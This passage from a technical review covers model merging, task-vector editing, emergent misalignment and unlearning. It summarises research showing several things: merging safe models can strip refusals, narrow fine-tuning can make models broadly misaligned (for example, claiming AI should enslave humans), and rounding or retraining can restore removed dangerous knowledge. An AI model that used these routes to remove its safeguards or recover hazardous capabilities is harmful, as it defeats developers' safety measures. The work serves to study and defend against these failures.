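Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings and averaged the weights. A uniform soup is the average of all the models. For a greedy soup, they tried adding the models in order of accuracy and kept each one only if it didn't lower the averaged model's accuracy on held-out images.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Five sets of unusual images |
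|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ordinary photographs but 3.6 percentage points better on unusual ones. A model's score on the standard test can therefore stay nearly the same while its performance on other inputs changes much more.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with differences between models. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, τ = θ_tuned − θ₀. The edited model has the weights

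θ₀ + λτ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 the fine-tuned one. Values in between interpolate, and values above 1 or below 0 extrapolate. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic texts it generated from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original model. The toxic share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

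They also added task vectors from different image tasks. With two tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy, and with all eight it kept 91.2%.

### When behavior changes steadily

Let f be a single number that describes the model's output on one prompt, such as the logit for complying minus the logit for refusing. Then

f(θ₀ + λτ) = f(θ₀) + λ∇f·τ + ½λ²τᵀHτ + higher terms,

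where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. If the term with λ² and the higher terms are small, the output changes in proportion to λ, and half the update has half the effect. This is the lazy regime described earlier.

For two updates τ₁ and τ₂, the combined change in f is the change from τ₁ alone, plus the change from τ₂ alone, plus an interaction that to second order equals

τ₁ᵀHτ₂.

Tests of the two separate models give no information about this interaction, because it is zero whenever one of the updates is missing.

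In the lazy regime, averaging the weights of several models has the same effect as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of CLIP models. They were about equally accurate at low learning rates, but averaging the outputs worked better at high ones, which suggests that interactions had become important. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports a similar pattern inside networks. The features of a model with two task vectors were approximately the sum of the features of two models with one task vector each.

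### Two updates that are harmless alone

The approximation can fail completely even in a network with two weights. Let

f(x) = w·a·x,

and start from (w, a) = (0, 0), where the output is always zero. The update (1, 0) sets w to 1 but leaves a at 0, so the output is still zero for every x. The update (0, 1) changes nothing either. Adding both gives (1, 1) and f(x) = x.

For a safety example, suppose that the logit gap in favor of complying with a harmful request is −4 + 8wa. The original model and the two models with one update each comply 1.8% of the time, so all three pass a test that allows 5%. The model with both updates complies 98.2% of the time and fails. Averaging the two models with one update gives (½, ½) and a compliance rate of about 12%, which also fails. The straight line between two models that pass can therefore contain models that fail.

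The first update changes how sensitive the output is to the weights. At (0, 0), a small change in either weight has no first-order effect on the output, but at (1, 0), a small change in a does. A developer could detect the update by measuring this sensitivity, but would miss it by looking only at outputs.

Real networks contain products like wa wherever one layer feeds another. LoRA adds another case, because its correction to a weight matrix is itself a product, BA. If someone merges two LoRA updates by adding their factors, the result is

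(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

Neither of the tested models contained the last two terms. Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ instead avoids these terms, but interactions between layers remain.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and they speculate that this is why the vectors interfere so little. But the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and still interact as strongly as they can. For two updates to interfere little, τ₁ᵀHτ₂ must be small, and that depends on the network as well as on the angle between the updates.

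### What merging does to refusals

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the merged model's safety. Merging can also remove refusals even when every parent model refuses. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that an attacker can cause individually safe language models to become unsafe when merged.

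More often, merging weakens a trait by diluting it. When only one of five specialist models has learned to refuse, averaging them keeps a fifth of the weight change that produced the refusals. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) compares ways of combining a safety specialist with other specialists. Among models with 4 billion weights, simple averages refused at most 25% of harmful requests. Adding task vectors raised this to 50%, and TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative changes, reached 68.5%. Both higher figures came from specialists trained for three times the reference length. A method that chose which specialists to include by their accuracy peaked at 23%, possibly because it left out the safety specialist when that model lowered accuracy. Greedy soups select models the same way, so they also risk leaving out the safety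 specialist.

Dilution can also work in the opposite direction. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse everything with one trained for classification. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, yet in every merge the refusals survived and the ability to classify was largely lost. In each layer, the refusal update was four to five times as large as the classification update. If two perpendicular updates have lengths 4.5 and 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer one and only 0.22 with the shorter one. The relative size of the updates was thus a good guide to which trait survived, but neither size alone would have been enough to tell.

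These results also show why refusal rates on harmful prompts need to be paired with a second measurement, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Both safety benchmarks in *SLIM* (2026) contain only harmful prompts, so the paper adds 940 harmless ones. On Llama, its proposed merging method improved safety but reduced multilingual quality.

Some researchers use merging to repair safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, interpolate between the update that made a model an expert in some field and the one that made its chat version safe. The resulting models were safer and remained useful in their field. *SafeMERGE* restores safety only in layers where fine-tuning has moved the weights away from safe behavior, as judged by cosine similarity. Both methods combine updates in the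 hope that their useful effects add up, so researchers have to test the merged model to see whether they worked.

### Steering traits with weight differences

A task vector from a single fine-tuning run contains more than the intended trait. Training on toxic comments, for example, also teaches a model to write short, informal texts. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) cancel much of this unintended change by fine-tuning the model twice on small datasets, once toward a behavior and once toward its opposite, and subtracting one update from the other. They then add or remove the difference to adjust the behavior. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues use a similar contrast to control writing style.

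Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to induce misaligned behavior for study. The effects often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than the effects of steering vectors before general abilities declined. The method could also partly reverse the sycophancy and loss of refusals that fine-tuning on another task had caused, while keeping the gains on that task.

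This is good evidence that moving a model along a direction in weight space changes some safety-relevant traits. But the model's abilities decline when the edit is too large, so a developer has to find a usable λ by testing. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting task vectors aggressively to remove bias frequently makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while a cautious edit may leave much of the bias in place.

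### Between a base model and its chat version

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between base models and their chat versions and measured safety along the way. They mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows a slight arc, but linear interpolation gave nearly the same results on tests of ability. In the table, λ is the share of the chat model, and higher scores are better. The safety scores come from ToxiGen, a test about toxic language.

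| λ | Gemma-3-12B: following instructions | Gemma-3-12B: safety | Qwen2.5-7B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.4 | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 82.8 |

At λ = 0.9, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as the chat model but had lost about two-thirds of the safety gain. A developer who chose λ by instruction-following alone would have lost most of that gain without noticing. Halfway between the two original models, however, Gemma was more accurate on a broad knowledge test than either of them, and much less overconfident than the chat model.

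Part of the jump in safety near λ = 1 may come from how the test measures safety. Gemma's score was nearly identical at every setting from 0 to 0.5, which suggests that it had reached a floor. Scoring answers as right or wrong can also make a gradual change look abrupt.

Hu and colleagues argue that a mixture is inherently at least as safe as the base model. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support this, since all nine mixtures scored between 57.8 and 59.3, below both parents, though the differences are small and may be noise. The argument would need support even without these figures, because in the two-weight example a mixture complies more often than either parent.

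Extrapolation did far more damage, so good performance at both endpoints is little evidence of how models beyond them will perform. Raising λ from 1.1 to 2 cut the score for following instructions from 75.4% to 10.3% and accuracy on hard math problems from 55.1% to 0.6%.

### Between direct answers and long reasoning

Some companies publish two versions of a model, one that answers directly and one that first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Interpolating between them could produce models that reason for a moderate time. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, tried this with two sizes of Qwen3. They were unsure it would work, because the distance between the versions was 7.9% of the length of the weight vector for the 4-billion-weight model and 3.8% for the 30-billion-weight model, compared with about 0.6% in two earlier successful merges.

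Despite the distance, no model on the line collapsed. Answers generally became longer and more accurate as λ, the share of the reasoning model, increased. Some mixtures, such as the smaller model at λ = 0.8, were more accurate than the reasoning model and wrote less. *MI-Distillation* (2026) found a similarly gradual shift in the content of smaller models' reasoning. In *OckBench* (2025), a mixture of the two Qwen3-4B versions scored 20.0%, slightly below the reasoning version but well above the direct version's 13.5%.

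Lan and colleagues also tried removing a random half of the weight differences and scaling up the rest to compensate, which almost completely destroyed the model's language ability. If the scaling doubles the remaining differences, each weight either equals its value in the first parent or overshoots its value in the second by the difference between the two. The damaged model is then exactly as far from the second parent as the first parent is, even though the first parent works well. In this case, distance alone doesn't predict whether a model will work.

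Along the line, accuracy and output length rose slowly at first, then quickly between λ = 0.6 and 0.7. Lan and colleagues examined this range in steps of 0.01 and found that, for the larger model, most of the gain on one math competition came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on a harder one between 0.61 and 0.65. On the hardest, significant improvement began only around 0.69. Side effects included inconsistent formatting in creative writing and stray markers from the reasoning format. The tests covered math, science and creative writing but not refusals.

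*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents a proposition that the loss of any mixture is at most slightly above the higher of the two parents' losses. The proof assumes that no barrier separates the parents because they share a pretrained ancestor. That assumption is doubtful in general, because Kwok and colleagues found barriers between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. Even a correct bound on average loss would not determine how the mixtures behave.

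### Emergent misalignment

A weight update can also have much broader effects than its training data suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was just as flawed in both cases, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

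Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training topics, with eight answers to each. Misaligned answers made up 26.8% of the total after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. The paper also tested ten held-out pairs of fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In nine of the ten, training shifted each model's relative preference toward the misaligned answer, so the shift was much more widespread than the models' own answers would suggest. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues report in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing in one narrow area can also cause emergent misalignment.

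The rank of an update is a poor predictor of how broadly it changes a model's behavior. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with full fine-tuning and also with a single rank-1 LoRA correction. A rank-1 correction computes one number from a layer's input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. This is enough to cause broad harm if the vector pushes the model toward harmful answers on many topics.

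Turner and colleagues also found that the direction of the rank-1 correction turned sharply over a short stretch of training. When they scaled up the corrections saved at different points in training, misaligned behavior appeared over the same stretch. A developer who tracked only the size of the update could easily have missed this transition.

A limit on the size of weight updates could even favor the more harmful of two solutions. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice while a KL penalty kept their answers on other topics the same. This produced a narrow solution, so the training data did not force the model to become broadly harmful. But the general solution, which is broadly harmful, reached a lower loss with a weight change of the same size, so it fits the data better within any such limit. It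 also withstood random changes to the weights better, and the narrow model drifted toward it when they removed the penalty and continued training.

Direction has been the most informative of the three. In an earlier paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from the activations of one misaligned model. Removing this direction from models trained on other data and with higher-rank updates greatly reduced their misalignment. Fierro and Roger compared fine-tuning updates with an "evil" direction in weight space and found preliminary evidence that similarity to this direction can reveal emergent misalignment. This test only works if the developer knows which trait to look for. *Watch the Weights* tries to avoid that requirement by analyzing the main directions of the weight change, without data resembling the model's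 training data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal signals on the test prompts, measured before fine-tuning, partly predicted how well aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterward.

All of these findings call for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, differences in the length of the training answers explained much of why a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when another judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general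 loss of ability. It therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

### When to trust a straight line

Whether tests of two models cover the line between them depends on how much the output bends along it. Let g(t) be the logit gap on one prompt at a fraction t of the way from one model to the other. If the second derivative of g never exceeds M in size, then g(t) differs from the straight line between its two end values by at most

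M·t(1 − t)/2,

which is largest in the middle, at M/8. On the line between the two updated models in the safety example, g(t) = −4 + 8t(1 − t) and M = 16. Testing only the endpoints leaves room for an error of 2, which is exactly what happens halfway, where the gap is −2. Testing at every tenth of the way reduces the possible error by a factor of 100, to 0.02.

Nobody can calculate M for a large language model, but a developer can estimate it from the logits at several points on the line. The estimate is likely to be small for short fine-tuning runs that start from the same model and use low learning rates. The estimate holds only for the prompts tested, and it is more reliable for the next token than for a long answer, where small changes can accumulate. Pass rates are a poor substitute for logits. The gains that Lan and colleagues measured on one competition occurred within a stretch covering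 3% of the line, so tests at every tenth of the line could have located the jump only roughly.

A developer who lets users choose λ needs this kind of evidence for the whole range, but a developer who deploys a single mixture can test that mixture directly, which takes no more work than testing either of the original models.

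## Weight distance and the return of removed behavior

Tests of a merged or fine-tuned model measure its current behavior, but anyone who holds the weights can train it further. This matters especially after unlearning, because further training can bring back the removed knowledge, even by accident. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public medical articles can lead an unlearned language model to produce harmful output again.

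Weight distance may be more useful for predicting whether removed behavior will return than for judging current behavior. If unlearning moved the weights only a short way, a little more training may be enough to undo its effect.

A model can keep traces of an ability it has lost. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model that had lost its first language, German, relearned it faster than control models did. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the model's earliest layers for those of a model that had never learned German.

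### Forgotten images

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in small image classifiers. They trained networks on 50,000 photographs in ten classes, then tried to make the networks forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Because the networks were small, the researchers could retrain one from scratch without those pictures for comparison. They chose unusual pictures because a network can recognize typical airplanes even if it was never trained on those particular pictures.

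The retrained network classified slightly under half of the 500 pictures correctly, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks for ten more passes through only the retained pictures. For some methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at about 50%, so general improvement at recognizing airplanes cannot explain the jump.

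SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods, trains a network to produce different outputs from the original on the forgotten images and similar outputs on the rest. A simple privacy test, which predicts whether a network was trained on a given image, was right only 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, close to chance. A developer who relied on that test would have missed the vulnerability.

### Distance as a predictor and a remedy

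Siddiqui and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods and found that those that moved the weights farther from the original generally resisted relearning better. The vulnerable networks also tended to have no loss barrier between them and the original, while the retrained network had one. That barrier is weak evidence of deletion, because retraining would probably have created one even with the 500 pictures included. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight can be enough to create a barrier.

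They then tried to create resistance on purpose, in three ways:

- Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retained images. In a network of 11 million weights, this noise has a length of about 66.
- Distance regularization trains on the retained images while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning, adapted from Lubana and colleagues, raises the loss halfway between the original and the new network.

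The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. The third, which created a high barrier but moved the weights less, was less effective, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider distance the more reliable predictor. The table gives results on a set of larger photographs, where "later training" again means training only on retained images.

| Method | Forgotten images, before later training | Forgotten images, after | Test images, after |
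|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Distance regularization | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

Here SCRUB and distance regularization had both removed little to begin with, but after distance regularization, later training lowered accuracy on the images to be forgotten instead of raising it. Both new methods lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points. Weight distortion was also fast. On the smaller photographs, a single pass of training after adding the noise was enough to hold accuracy on the images to be forgotten to 61% after later training, while ordinary training with weight decay needed 100 passes to hold it to 66%. But distance regularization depends on its settings. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to a network twice as large without retuning it, the network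 became vulnerable to relearning.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Of the three methods it compares, the one that changed the weights most was also significantly more resistant to relearning.

Distance cannot cause the resistance, though. Suppose a developer reorders the neurons of a network unlearned with SCRUB. The network is now far from the original, probably with a barrier in between, but it will relearn exactly as fast as before because training treats the reordered neurons the same way. Distance can predict resistance only when it reflects some other change that unlearning made.

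### Which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes that this other change is in the weights that matter most for the forgotten data. Its score, FRAG, compares how much an update changed each weight with how much the forgotten and retained texts use that weight. For a weight W, let x_f and x_r be the strength of the signal that reaches it on forgotten and retained texts. Then, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

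F = |W|·x_f/x_r, R = |W|·x_r/x_f, and FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D is the squared change in the weight and the cosines run over all the weights.

For example, suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. Their signals are 2 and 1 on forgotten texts and 1 and 2 on retained texts, so F is (2, 0.5) and R is (0.5, 2). An update that changes only the first weight has a FRAG of 0.73. An update of the same length that changes only the second weight has a FRAG of −0.73, and one that changes both equally has a FRAG of zero.

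The gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal that reaches it. If retained texts produce almost no signal at a weight, training on them can hardly change it, so an edit to that weight should survive. This argument weakens when later training includes forgotten texts, which produce a signal at that weight again.

The researchers tested the score on language models that had to forget facts about fictitious authors. They measured extraction strength, which is 0.4 if a model must be given the first 60% of an answer to complete the rest correctly. The table shows averages for a Llama model with a billion weights before and after training on forgotten and retained texts together. FRP, the researchers' own method, sets weights to zero if they matter much more for forgotten than for retained texts.

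| Method | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Extraction before | Extraction after | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten texts | – | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.520 |
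| FRP | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but extraction strength rose three times as much after RMU. Selective pruning moved the weights farther than FRP did but resisted relearning slightly less well. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.36 for weight distance and −0.78 for FRAG, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Because FRP follows the same principle as FRAG, the researchers repeated the analysis without the FRP models. The correlation for weight distance weakened to −0.10, while FRAG's was still −0.74.

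FRAG separates pruning methods from methods that change nearly all the weights, but it is little help in ranking the latter. Among them, RMU had the highest score, yet the model treated with it relearned the most. The same was true in a model with three billion weights. The better methods also made the models less useful. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, FRP lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 79% to 67%.

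In the same paper, adding noise of length 404 to the Qwen model moved it almost as far as FRP did, but its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell only from 58% to 56%. Later training didn't raise that accuracy, because the noise had removed almost nothing that could return. A developer who looked only at distance and the absence of relearning would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked.

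Relearning also depends on the data used in later training. Siddiqui and colleagues saw a weaker effect when they used new images instead of the retained ones. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that language models recovered forgotten answers after training on sentences with the same form about other people or things, but not after training on sentences with a different form about the same people or things. A developer who tests only with training data on the forgotten topic could therefore underestimate the risk of relearning.

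### Rounding the weights

Forgotten knowledge can return without any training. Companies often use quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a small number of values, to reduce the memory the model needs. In the opening example of *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), rounding brought a model's retention of the forgotten knowledge back to about 89%. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models made to forget news articles kept an average of about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to 4 bits.

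*QUAIL* (2026) gives the usual formula for rounding to N bits:

Q(w) = Δ·round((w − w_min)/Δ) + w_min, with Δ = (w_max − w_min)/2^N.

Suppose the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8. With 4 bits, the allowed values are Δ = 0.1 apart. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.312 to 0.304, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two weights round to different values, 0.3125 and 0.30625. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning typically uses very low learning rates to protect a model's other abilities, so the weight changes are often too small to survive 4-bit rounding but can survive 8-bit rounding.

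This explanation is probably incomplete. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 0.008 moves about 8% of them to a different rounded value, and each of those moves by the full 0.1. The average change is still 0.008, but the straight-line distance between the two rounded models is about 3.5 times the distance between the unrounded ones. Rounding therefore replaces many small changes with a few large ones, and this does not necessarily cancel the combined effect of the small changes.

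*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* offers a second explanation, that unlearning often works only in a narrow region of weight space. In the example, rounding moves a typical weight by about 0.03, nearly four times as far as unlearning did, so it could easily move the model out of such a region.

Some removal methods withstand rounding better. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) makes larger changes in a few layers, so more of the changes exceed half the rounding step. *KUDA* (2026) reports that removed knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful.

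Forgetting that survives rounding of the weights can still be undone by training. When Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of their image classifiers, accuracy on the forgotten pictures hardly changed until precision was reduced to about 8 bits, at which point the networks stopped working altogether. But some of these networks relearned the pictures almost perfectly after a little training.

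### Connected models with different weaknesses

Researchers have also used mode connectivity to compare unlearned models with one another. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a random 5% of the usual forget set can be enough for unlearning. With RMU, a language model unlearned on this subset answered 28% of dangerous biology questions correctly, compared with 31% after unlearning on the full set and 25% for guessing. Performance on the forgotten topics stayed nearly constant along the straight line in weight space between models unlearned on the small and full sets.

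The connected models did not always relearn at the same rate. In some experiments, including one with later training on school math problems, models that had been unlearned with less data recovered more of the removed biology knowledge, or recovered it faster. Pal and colleagues suggest that later training can override unlearning when it uses more examples than the unlearning did.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for curved paths between unlearned models, along which loss stays low on retained data and high on forgotten data. They often found such paths. Along one of them, the models' knowledge of forgotten and retained news articles hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage, for which zero is best, varied between −100 and +100. A developer who measured only the models' knowledge of the articles could pick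 a model from this path that reveals which articles it trained on.

They also followed the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Forgetting happened late along this line, and the model stopped repeating texts word for word before it lost the knowledge in them. A partial step back toward the original could therefore restore much of what unlearning removed, which fits the idea that unlearning works only in a narrow region.

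Most unlearned models were not linearly connected to a model retrained without the forgotten data. Cheng and Amiri infer from this that unlearning usually works through different mechanisms from retraining. They rely on the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues that models use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected. Cheng and Amiri also claim that NPO resembles retraining, but this claim is weaker because it relies on the converse, that linearly connected models use similar mechanisms.

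Connectivity had one practical benefit. Averaging several models along a path between two NPO models lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 24.1% to 21.5% and made the averaged model more resistant to relearning from Wikipedia text. Cheng and Amiri attribute this resistance to a smoother loss around the averaged model.

### Behavior that returns by another route

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether a behavior removed by editing particular weights returns only if later training reverses the edit. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In each model, they identified a direction in the internal signals associated with refusing, and edited the weights to remove or weaken it. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then trained the models on a general collection of questions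 and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, and the rate rose to 61%.

Across 20 runs, later training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. These runs included a second edit, which shortened answers, and a second kind of training. How much a behavior recovered did not correlate significantly with how much the edited direction recovered (0.23). Training based on a reward model left refusals at 7%, perhaps because it pushed the models much less strongly toward refusing.

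A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + 10b, and starts at a = 4.6 and b = 0, so it refuses 99% of the time. An edit sets a to 0, which lowers refusals to 50%. Training the model to refuse then changes b ten times as fast as a, because z is ten times as sensitive to b. When refusals are back at 99%, b is about 0.46 and a is about 0.046, so training has reversed only 1% of the edit.

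The edit moved this model's weights a distance of 4.6 from the original, but moving them only 0.46 restored the behavior. Many models besides the original have the behavior, and one of them may be much closer to the edited model. Distance from the original is therefore only an upper limit on how far the weights have to move to restore the behavior. A short distance is a reason to worry, but a long one does not establish that the behavior is hard to restore.

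Glass and colleagues did not identify the route by which the behavior returns in real models. The returning behavior in their experiment was desirable, but an edit that adds a safeguard could lose its effect in the same way. They recommend retesting the behavior after any further training, because confirming that the edit is intact is not enough.

### Guarantees on retraining speed

A stronger defense would come with a proof that retraining must be slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from standard results on how many steps training needs. If the loss is convex and its curvature never exceeds L, the best standard method that uses only gradients can bring the loss within ε of its minimum in about

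√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε)

steps, where θ₀ is the published model and θ* is a setting at which the loss is lowest. This is a limit on how many steps are enough, and some tasks may need far fewer. A larger value therefore doesn't prove that a particular harmful task will train slowly.

According to the formula, increasing either the distance or the curvature should slow training. The relevant distance is to any weights that perform the harmful task, not to the original model. Rosati and colleagues consider distance a poor target because pretrained models are already close to good solutions for many tasks and earlier attempts to increase the distance were ineffective.

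They increase the curvature instead. Suppose the loss is ½(10,000x² + y²). Each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η. To keep x from growing without limit, η must be kept below about 0.0002, and at that learning rate y takes about 3,500 steps to halve. If the 10,000 were replaced by 1, a single step with η = 1 would reach the minimum.

Their method, SpecDef, changes a model's weights without changing its outputs, much like the symmetries described earlier. They prove a lower limit on the resulting curvature, which depends on the sizes of the weight matrices and how well they line up with one another. In experiments, scores on standard tests changed by at most about one percentage point.

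Rosati and colleagues tested resistance by training models on dangerous biology. At one learning rate, nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been unlearned with methods other than SpecDef passed 60% accuracy after an average of 20 to 66 steps. A different model, whose developers had filtered relevant documents out of its training data, took 126 steps. With SpecDef at a high enough setting, training broke the model at every learning rate tested. The researchers count this as a success because a broken model is useless to an attacker. At weak settings, however, SpecDef could make training faster.

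Their second main theorem shows that an attacker with enough knowledge can defeat a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef, and restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing accidental misuse, where slower training can help, and stopping a determined attacker, where it offers little security. SpecDef also slows training on every task, so it would hinder a company adapting the published model to its own documents.

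## Measuring change in outputs instead of weights

Distance between weights is an unreliable guide to a model's current behavior and only a rough guide to how easily a removed behavior returns. A developer could instead measure the change in outputs, for example with KL divergence. A guarantee about outputs would not need premise 2 of the first section's argument, that outputs change little while the weights stay inside a region. Much of the evidence on whether output measures work better comes from research on forgetting, where a model loses old skills while it learns a new task.

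### Predicting what a model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on fixed example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has it write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL preserved far more of the old skills. The difference was largest in math, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

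Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test called ParityMNIST to find out what predicts forgetting. A network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Many different models can therefore solve the task perfectly. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on classifying clothing, then continued with parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One supervised version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any correct answer. Using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they fitted a curve between forgetting and each possible predictor and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

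| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Largest change in any event's probability | 0.80 |
| Straight-line change in output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Straight-line change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes (L1) | 0.34 |

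The straight-line change in output probabilities predicted forgetting no better than the best weight measures, so looking at outputs was not enough by itself. The Fisher result is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, and for small changes this measure should track how far the model's answers on that task have moved. In many runs, the weights probably moved too far for the approximation to hold.

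In the language models, KL(original‖new) had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. The figures for weight measures come only from the small network, so the size of KL's advantage over them in language models is less certain.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

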